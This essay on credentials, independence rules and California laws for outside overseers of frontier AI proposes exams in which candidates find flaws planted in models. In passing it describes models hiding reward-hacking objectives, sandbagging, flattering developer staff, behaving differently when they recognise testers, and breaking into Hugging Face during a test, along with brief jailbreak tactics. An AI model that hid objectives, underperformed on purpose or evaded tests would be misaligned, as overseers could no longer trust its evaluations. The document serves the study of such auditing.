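# Credentials and Conflict-of-Interest Rules for Independent Overseers of Frontier AI

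## Who checks frontier AI, and why no credential exists

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best, while each law sets its own threshold. Developers test their models before release, but they are in a hurry to launch, and the public sees little of what the tests covered or left out. Governments and customers have therefore asked for outside checks. Developers have recently done so too, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists confirming safety claims and supplementing in-house expertise among the uses of outside assessment. An overseer is any outside person or organisation that does this checking.

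Demand for overseers grew quickly in 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. The same month, Illinois adopted a law that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the voluntary White House accord signed by the largest developers in September includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. California enacted two laws on the subject, the FRONTIER Act is pending in Congress, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host evaluators inside the company. None of these laws, bills or pledges could call for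 a licensed AI auditor, as company law calls for a licensed accountant, because no such licence exists.

### The overseers

Most of the best-known overseers are small non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) investigates whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio measures their capabilities in biology because they might help people make weapons. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) works on how audits should run. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI.

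Commercial evaluators include Vals AI, which builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for particular industries, and EquiStamp, whose work includes tests of hacking skill. Accounting and consulting firms have the staff that the specialists lack, and one of them, Accenture, will supply evaluators to Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty.

Governments run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit that testing with exposing safety problems that developers then fixed. CAISI, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST, also writes voluntary guidelines. According to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce gave it that job in June 2025. Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science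 (2026), which nine countries and the European Union set up under an earlier name in November 2024.

These evaluators are tiny beside the companies they examine, which employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, when TIME profiled it in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It had about 35 at some point before August 2026, according to a Business Insider figure cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026). Vals AI grew from eight people to roughly 30 during 2026. Apollo is assembling a team of six for four months for its first assessment inside OpenAI, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

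Funding for independent overseers has grown faster than the supply of people to do the work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024, the organisation's first institutional-scale funding. CNBC found in METR's tax filing that its contributions for all of 2024 came to $13.6 million. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million, according to its *Updates*. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Commitments may pay out over several years, so METR's figures for 2024 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. Still, they are consistent with what METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider, which was that the constraint was talent, not money. METR's job postings offered up to $503,000.

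### Evaluating, verifying and auditing

People in the field use "evaluator," "verifier" and "auditor" loosely, but the differences matter for deciding who is qualified. An evaluator tests what a model can do and how it behaves. A verifier confirms that one specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. An auditor checks a developer's systems and conduct against a stated standard or promise, and the developer being examined is called the auditee. An audit can include evaluations and verifications, but it also covers records, decisions and interviews with staff.

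Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model with dangerous skill in biology unless certain safeguards are running. An evaluator measures the model's skill in biology. A verifier checks the company's claim that the safeguards are running. An auditor examines whether the company kept its promise by finding out who approved the release, what evidence they had, and whether anyone overruled the safety team.

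So far most of the work has been evaluation. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments focused on models' capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, with comparatively little on how companies govern risk. They thought frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. This is awkward for lawmakers because the Illinois law will require compliance audits, while overseers' experience is mostly in testing models.

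### What a credential does

A credential lets strangers rely on work they cannot check themselves. Investors read a company's accounts without redoing the audit, and patients have surgery without testing their surgeon's skill. Credentials come in several strengths, and proposals for AI oversight draw on all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Entry on a public list, usually without a test of competence | The owner of a new café in England registers with the local council, which cannot refuse |
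| Certification | A statement by a certifying body that a person or firm has met a standard; others may still practise | A car mechanic passes a trade body's exams and displays its badge, while the uncertified garage next door stays open |
| Licence | Legal permission without which nobody may do the work | A barber in the United States needs a state licence to cut hair for money |
| Accreditation | A formal finding that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify | An outside body examines the staff, equipment and methods of a laboratory that tests tap water |

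Accountants and doctors need a licence to practise. Licensing depends on a body of knowledge stable enough to set an exam on, a period of supervised practice, and a board that can take the licence away. Two accountants with the same papers and the same accounting rules should reach much the same view of a company's books. The system is far from foolproof. Licensed professionals audited Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses exposed enormous frauds. A licence is evidence of competence, but it does not show whether its holder will stand up to a large client.

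### Why AI oversight has no equivalent

Methods for testing AI are still changing. In 2025 NIST outlined a standard for AI testing and evaluation, but did not expect it to prescribe particular methods because they were changing so much. Researchers told NPR some of the reasons. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on loss of control, said it is very hard to show that a test result holds outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from single models to systems of several interacting agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess".

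Models also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An exam question on how to spot such recognition would have gone out of date within a few generations of models.

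Evaluation is still useful. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence, obtained with the same imperfect methods, that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But the field has not agreed on what every competent practitioner must know. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports little agreement even on which risks are the key ones. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available guidance and found that few resources cover an assessment from beginning to end or offer evidence that they work in practice. UK AISI (2026) recorded that the governments' network completed its first best-practice document for outside evaluators only in July 2026. UK AISI also lists questions that practitioners left open at a meeting on evaluation, including what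 to prioritise when time and money run short, and how much of a method to publish when publication could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

The knowledge needed to check frontier AI is broad as well as unsettled. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes policy guidelines that call for expertise ranging from cybersecurity to mental health. No single exam could cover that range, which is some reason to think that credentials should go to teams rather than individuals.

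There is also no professional body that can bar an evaluator from practising. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and AVERI, so the proposal comes partly from within the field it would regulate. Existing arrangements are voluntary. A number of evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation is often expected to need 20 business days. SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure shows that OpenAI agreed to give it five for the Astra model, and that it ended up with four. The disclosure was useful because it made the shortfall public,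 but no professional body had the power to act on it.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an overseer's judgement, or that would look to a reasonable observer as if it could. Financial auditors have long made the same distinction. An overseer is independent in fact if no tie sways its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties would see no reason to doubt that judgement. Rules rely heavily on appearance because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind.

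Financial ties and biased findings do not always go together. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the company's AI tools to enterprises. A sceptic could reasonably question a favourable finding from Accenture's evaluators, even if they had not shaded it. Bias is harder to catch when an evaluator has no financial tie. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to watching what they say because they hope the companies will "let us back in". An evaluator who softens a finding for that reason is not independent, even with no financial conflict.

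METR is a middle case. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. It has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

### The people who know most

It is hard to build a supply of overseers mainly because the people who know most about frontier models often have the closest ties to the companies that make them. Only a handful of companies hold the training data, intermediate versions and monitoring systems of a frontier model, whereas a medical student can learn in any teaching hospital. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. People therefore tend to gain deep knowledge either by working for a developer or by getting a developer's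 permission to examine its systems.

At least at the best-known organisations, the staff include people who used to work for AI developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names two colleagues who came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes explains that keeping up with safety research means hiring people who might otherwise work at the developers, and competing with the developers' pay. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) identifies two hazards in hiring from this pool: former employees may still own shares that they cannot yet sell, and assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

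Still, a past employer is a poor guide to present loyalty. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and that she left partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. People like her know where to look and what a company might prefer to leave out. Barring them all would probably reduce overseers' competence more than it increased trust in them, at least while the field is this small.

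Some overseers have other backgrounds. Steinhardt is a Berkeley computer scientist, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions recent hires straight from leading PhD programmes. These people may have no former employer to protect, but they still depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

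## What an overseer must be able to do, and how to test it

Overseers come from AI developers, universities, governments and accounting firms, and their skills differ. Anyone designing a credential therefore has to start from the work overseers do, which divides into five tasks.

| Task | A typical question | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Could the model give real help to someone making a biological weapon? | Measurement and statistics; drawing out a model's best performance; knowledge of the risk, in this case biology |
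| Safeguard testing | Could a determined user get that help despite the protections? | Attack techniques; inventiveness; knowledge of the risk |
| Security review | Could an intruder copy the model or corrupt its training data? | Breaking into computer systems; knowing how developers train and store models |
| Governance review | Who could have stopped the release, and what did they know? | Interviewing; reading company records; knowing the law and the developer's promises |
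| Judgement of evidence | Does the evidence support the developer's claim that the risk is low? | Spotting weak reasoning; weighing conflicting findings; writing a clear conclusion |

### What each task involves

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* gives outside evaluators detailed guidance on capability testing. The evaluator first defines exactly what a test should measure, then chooses questions or exercises that measure it, checks that they are hard enough to tell strong models apart, and considers whether the model saw them during training. The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best possible performance. A poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless. Because another AI model often marks the answers, the evaluator should also check a sample of the marks against human judgement.

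These steps require knowledge of the risk as well as of AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a test on dangerous pathogens. A high score might show that a model could help build a weapon, or only that it has learned a lot of microbiology, and it takes a biologist to tell which. According to the report, people with both this kind of expertise and skill in elicitation are scarce.

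The network's guidance covers only capability tests that a computer runs and marks, using questions that somebody else wrote. It does not cover tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results. Someone who had mastered all of the guidance would be ready for a first job in evaluation, but not to lead an assessment of a frontier developer.

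Safeguard testers try to make the model misbehave. They may press it over a long conversation until it stops refusing, or write the name of a chemical in an unusual notation that the model has not learned to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that results depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss new attacks. If a tester finds nothing, readers of the report cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong or the tester is weak unless they know how good the tester is. Proof of skill is therefore especially valuable for safeguard testers.

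Security review can draw on penetration testers, an established profession whose members break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Brundage and colleagues worry about gaps between ordinary security work and work on attacks peculiar to AI, such as slipping harmful examples into training data. A penetration tester may not think to examine the training data, nor an AI evaluator the office network. They therefore recommend that the lead auditor see the security findings, even when the developer hires the penetration testers separately.

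Governance review looks more like traditional audit. Kim and colleagues built a kit for it, with a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role and a rubric for scoring a company's practices. They tried the kit on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early evidence that the kit was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. Neither tool resembled a frontier model, and interviews may go differently at a company that is rushing to launch one.

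Judging the evidence is probably the hardest of the five tasks to teach. The Frontier Model Forum lists common errors in developers' safety arguments, including treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety, citing only favourable results, and relying on untested assumptions. These errors are fairly easy to put in an exam, but real cases are messier. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded, very roughly, that AI development there was moving twice as fast as in previous years.

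METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An overseer in that position needs to reach a conclusion from ambiguous evidence and to have negotiated beforehand what it can tell the public about redactions.

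AI models are not yet good substitutes for people in designing evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The same models did better at coding. An examiner should therefore give little weight to writing code and more to designing tests and interpreting the results.

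### Why a team should hold the credential

Few people could do all five tasks well. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, describes expertise as split between two communities. Assurance professionals understand independence, evidence and what it means to stand behind a written opinion, while AI researchers understand how models fail and how to detect those failures. A credential that required every individual to have both kinds of expertise would exclude nearly everyone now in the field.

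Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who brings in specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit, including their work. In their accreditation scheme, a basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. People could add endorsements in specialties such as alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify based on their credentialed staff and internal quality controls. People without credentials could take limited roles, such as technical analysis, which would let newcomers learn on real audits.

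The main risk of a team credential is that no single member takes responsibility. The paper proposes making one person accountable and suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial audit. A second problem is turnover. If a firm's only biologist leaves, the firm is no longer competent to assess biological risk, even though it is still accredited. It would be safer to accredit the firm for each specialty separately and suspend an endorsement when the staff who qualified the firm for it leave.

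There is still a case for testing individuals. The lead auditor has to recognise when a specialist's work is poor, and customers cannot otherwise tell whether a firm's junior staff are as capable as its impressive founders. It is probably most sensible to have an individual credential for lead auditors and an organisational one for everything else, with a practical examination that the team takes together.

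### How a credential is made

Someone has to turn a law's competence requirement into a test. The usual process starts with a job analysis, in which practitioners describe what they do, how often they do it, and how much harm results when they do it badly. The certifying body uses this analysis to write a syllabus that gives more space to the most important tasks. It then sets an exam, and a panel of experts sets the pass mark by estimating how a barely competent candidate would perform. Many professions also require supervised practice. Holders must renew the credential periodically by retaking an exam or showing that they have kept up to date.

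Under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people, a certifying body should base its scheme on an analysis of the job, examine candidates fairly and consistently, keep exam material secure, and have rules for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certificates. The standard contains no subject-matter requirements for AI or any other field. A body that both trains and certifies people has an interest in its own students passing, and the standard treats this as a threat to impartiality that the body must control.

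This would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. The field is so small that a job analysis would have to draw on a few organisations, which might mistake their own habits for good practice. The same people would probably write the syllabus, teach it, set the exam and hold the first certificates. Experts from neighbouring fields, such as security testing and experimental psychology, could supply some outside judgement, but they would need help to understand the work.

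ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies what such a system should contain. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements about AI to the general rules for certification bodies, including what an audit team must know. It is the closest existing template for a team credential, but because it covers how a company manages AI, an audit team could meet its requirements without being able to tell whether a particular AI model is dangerous. For frontier AI, it would fit the governance review well and the other four tasks poorly.

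### Certificates that already exist

Several organisations already certify individuals in AI audit or governance. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. IAPP, originally an association for privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes detailed audit criteria for particular laws and certifies people who can apply them.

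| Certificate | Intended holder | What the candidate is examined on | Includes hands-on testing of a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | An experienced auditor who already holds a recognised audit qualification | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques, by multiple choice | No |
| IAPP, Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional | Anyone working on AI policy or compliance, with no earlier qualification needed | How AI works, relevant laws and standards, and how to govern its development and use, by multiple choice | No |
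| ForHumanity, certified auditor | Someone who will audit against ForHumanity's criteria | The criteria for a given scheme, such as one based on European data protection law | No |

These certificates are evidence that a person knows the vocabulary, the law and the routines of audit, which machine-learning researchers often do not. ISACA's comes closest to an overseer's work because it builds on an existing audit qualification. None is evidence that its holder could get past a model's safeguards or notice that an evaluation measured the wrong thing.

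Customers seem to put little trust in existing credentials. Fathom found that large companies looking for an evaluator call one of a handful of recognised names, and it concluded that existing credentials "often prove very little". Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that a candidate's LinkedIn profile may sound amazing, but a client has no way to find out whether the person has ever done the work. This is a reason to test candidates by having them do some of that work.

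### Examining people with planted flaws

A practical examination needs problems with known answers, and frontier AI has few. If a candidate examines a real model and reports that it is safe, nobody can grade the answer. Examiners can instead train a model to behave badly in a specific way, hide this from the candidate, and see whether the candidate finds it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means gaming the scoring system used in training instead of doing what the designers wanted, and then trained it further to conceal that aim. Four teams who did not know the aim investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one flaw are too few to set a pass mark, but the exercise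 shows that people can sit such a test and that examiners can mark it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a later game in which teams had only black-box access: they could send messages to a model and read its replies but not look inside it. That access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. An examiner therefore has to give every candidate the same access, or the test will measure access as well as skill.

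An exercise like this works only once, because people who know the answer cannot take it again. *AuditBench* makes it easier to produce new ones. The researchers took Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One version gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. Another invents citations when asked about AI safety. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which made 56 models.

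To compare methods of investigation, the researchers then had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigate the models. The agent could name ten possible behaviours for each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58% with its best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the model under test to continue.

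Difficulty depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents describing the bad behaviour and had the weaker training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% on models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training against confession. Two exams with the same number of flaws could therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so an examiner would have to try out the flaws on people of known ability first.

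The agent also failed in ways that a human candidate might. Some models grew more and more excitable as a conversation went on. When the agent received summaries that described this directly, it wrongly answered that the behaviour was flattery. Candidates should therefore have to explain what they found, and examiners should mark them on whether the explanation is right.

The method can be used on more than models. An examiner could test governance review with company records in which the person who approved a release never saw the safety results, and security review with a practice network that has known weaknesses. To test how candidates judge evidence, the examiner could give them an evaluation report containing a faulty marking scheme or a circular argument. One exam could combine all of these, and a team could divide the work as it would on a real audit.

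Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their kind of training alters a small and fairly recognisable part of the model, whereas a flaw that arose gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Passing would therefore be evidence of skill, but it would not show that the candidate could find whatever is wrong with the next frontier model. Candidates may also find faults that nobody planted, because the original model had quirks of its own, so examiners need a way to credit real faults that are not on the answer sheet.

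### How many flaws are enough

Suppose an exam contains ten planted flaws and candidates must find at least seven to pass. A weak candidate has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, and a strong candidate has an 80% chance. If finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding exactly seven, eight, nine and ten flaws.

For the weak candidate there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven hits, 45 contain eight, ten contain nine and one contains ten. That makes 176 passing patterns, so about 17% of weak candidates, or roughly one in six, would get a certificate. A strong candidate, with an 80% chance of finding each flaw, passes about 88% of the time, so roughly one strong candidate in eight would be refused a certificate.

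Adding flaws while keeping the pass mark at 70% reduces both errors.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Passes with 7 of 10 | Passes with 14 of 20 | Passes with 28 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| 60% | 38% | 25% | 13% |
| 80% | 88% | 91% | 96% |

Doubling the exam to 20 flaws cuts the weak candidate's chance of passing by about two-thirds but barely raises the strong candidate's. Candidates near the pass mark are harder to sort. Someone who finds 60% of flaws passes a 20-flaw exam a quarter of the time and a 40-flaw exam 13% of the time. If each flaw took half a day to investigate, a 40-flaw exam would occupy one person for 20 working days, about as long as an entire independent evaluation is often expected to take under AEF-1. A team of four could divide 20 flaws and finish in two and a half days, which seems a more reasonable compromise.

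These figures assume that the flaws are independent, which may not be true in practice. If eight of the ten can be found with the same technique, a candidate who happens to know it will do very well and one who does not will fail, whatever their other skills. The exam then works like a much shorter one. Examiners should choose flaws that need different methods, with a few of each kind rather than many of one.

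The examiner must also penalise false alarms. A candidate who reported every conceivable fault would find all ten flaws but be useless as an overseer. Some of the models and files in the exam should therefore have nothing planted in them, and candidates should lose marks for confidently reporting problems that are not there. *AuditBench* shows how such mistakes can arise. One of its tools was designed to push models towards honesty, but the models often falsely admitted to misconduct, which the agent then investigated. The agent's success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below its rate using conversation alone.

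Candidates will use AI tools in the exam, as they do on the job, which complicates the choice of flaws. An agent that finds 58% of flaws would pass the ten-flaw exam about a third of the time. On the easiest group of models, the agent found the planted behaviour in 86.6% of runs with its best tool. At that rate, a candidate who only ran the agent would pass about 97% of the time. Banning the tools would make the exam unrealistic, so it is better to run the best available agents on each flaw beforehand and keep mainly the flaws they often miss.

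### How soon a credential goes stale

Several professional certificates last two or three years, which is too long for parts of this work because model capabilities are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest time-horizon figures in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, it doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

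Suppose an evaluator learns to use a set of tasks that take a person between one and ten hours, and the best model can complete only the shortest. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in 12 months, and the best model will reach the longest tasks in the set. That length would grow about a hundredfold over a two-year certificate and about a thousandfold over three years. The evaluator's working methods also have to change as tasks get longer. One person can read the full record of an agent's work on an hour-long task, but has to sample the record or use automated help when the task would have taken a person several days.

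The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift the 12-month figure by about five weeks at most. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this hardly matters for renewal, because an error that changes all the measurements by the same factor does not change how fast they grow. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

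A year is therefore a reasonable maximum between renewals of the practical part of a capability-testing credential. This figure is rough because growth in models' time horizons doesn't directly measure how quickly an evaluator's skills become outdated, and time horizons measure only one kind of ability. Interviewing, statistics and professional ethics change much more slowly, so renewal every three years should be enough for them. Safeguard and security testing probably need yearly renewal too, because attackers keep inventing new techniques.

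Annual exams would take skilled people away from a field that has too few of them. A certifying body could instead accept recent work, such as an evaluation from the past year that describes its methods in enough detail for another expert to review. Anyone who had done no testing that year would retake the practical exam.

### Would a syllabus freeze immature methods?

Many researchers would object that it is too early for any of this. Once an exam exists, people study for it, teachers teach to it, and regulators come to treat its contents as good practice. *AuditBench* supports the worry. Sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, have attracted so much research that a committee writing a syllabus might well have made them compulsory. The exam would then have rewarded the wrong skill, because they gave the agent little help on any of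 the main types of model, although they did help it find one particular behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues share the concern and note that standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They also warn that if standards are too loose, developers can look for the auditor with the most convenient opinion. They propose keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods change. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, similarly told Fathom that a standard should set out what an evaluation has to accomplish without dictating which test to run.

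An exam with planted flaws suits this approach because candidates may use any method to find them. When a better technique appears, candidates who use it will pass more often, without a change to the syllabus. The choice of flaws would still reflect what the examiners believe can go wrong. If no one had thought of a model that behaves differently for its own developer's staff, no exam would include one. Publishing the flaws after each sitting and inviting outsiders to propose new ones would reduce this problem but not remove it.

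The objection is stronger against a licence than against a voluntary certificate, because a bad licensing exam would keep good evaluators out of work, while they and their customers could ignore a bad certificate. It would be prudent to run the exam as a voluntary certificate for a few rounds first, to see whether passing it predicts better audits. One check would be to give several certified teams the same evidence and see whether they reach similar conclusions, a measure of audit quality that Brundage and colleagues also recommend. Another would be to have a second team repeat a sample of real audits and compare how much certified and uncertified teams had missed.

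## Registers, designations and licences: how overseers are admitted and removed

No practical exam for overseers exists yet, and neither California's new laws nor the main federal bill requires applicants to find a planted flaw or take any other test. Applicants describe their people and methods in writing, and a government official then files the description, compares it with published criteria or approves it as adequate. These three procedures correspond roughly to a register, a designation and a licence.

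Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI oversight on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up the designation of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government recognises as competent to assess AI risks. Licensing appears in the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

### California's register

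AB 1405 gives the job to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A ban on unregistered practice sounds like a licence, but the Act gives the agency no test of competence to apply at the door. The applicant supplies:

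- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of itself and its services, in 500 words at most;
- its standard operating procedure, which names any standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes the auditor's submission with a registration number and a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement. An auditor with no certifications could truthfully leave the certifications line blank and still register.

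The Act does require a registered auditor to assign people who collectively have the knowledge and skills for the audit, including any specialist expertise. Nobody checks this beforehand, so the auditor is the first to judge whether its team is competent. The agency can adopt further professional standards, including on competence, so the register may become stricter over time.

Much of the testing that overseers do today probably falls outside the Act. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An audit of whether a developer had followed its framework would therefore probably count, even though Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California does not require such an audit. A test of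 whether a model could help someone make a weapon probably would not count, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls. If so, METR and SecureBio could keep testing models without registering.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. It may remove an auditor for any violation of the Act and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor written reasons and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The Act sets no fine of its own.

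Complaints about a lenient audit would most likely come from the auditor's own employees. The developer has no reason to object, and outsiders may never see the report, because the Act requires the auditor to give it to the developer but doesn't require either of them to publish it. The Act forbids auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report violations. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their findings for ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct an old audit.

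Licensed accountants must register, but the Act treats them as meeting its rules on independence, competence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes the board's concern that an earlier version of the bill could create overlapping responsibilities for overseeing the same people. The final arrangement reduces the overlap, but it also means that a board set up to regulate accountants may have to decide whether somebody competently audited a frontier developer, without any obvious expertise in such audits.

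Even a register without an entrance test is expensive to run. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year for the website, staff and complaint handling, according to the committee. The enacted version also has a removal procedure, which could add to the cost. Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable costs of the scheme. If fees covered the full estimate, 1,000 registered auditors would each pay $5,000 to $10,000 a year, while 50 would each pay $100,000 to $200,000, a large sum for a small non-profit. The number of auditors could be fairly high, because the register covers auditors of every kind of AI system, not only frontier models. The Legislature could also subsidise the register.

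### California's designation

SB 813 requires the same agency to exercise some judgement. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit their qualifications, evidence that they meet the criteria, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify this information.

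The agency must consider at least four things about an applicant: whether it can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them, whether its staff have "sufficient technical expertise", how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses. The Act does not define sufficient expertise or set a deadline for the agency to designate anyone.

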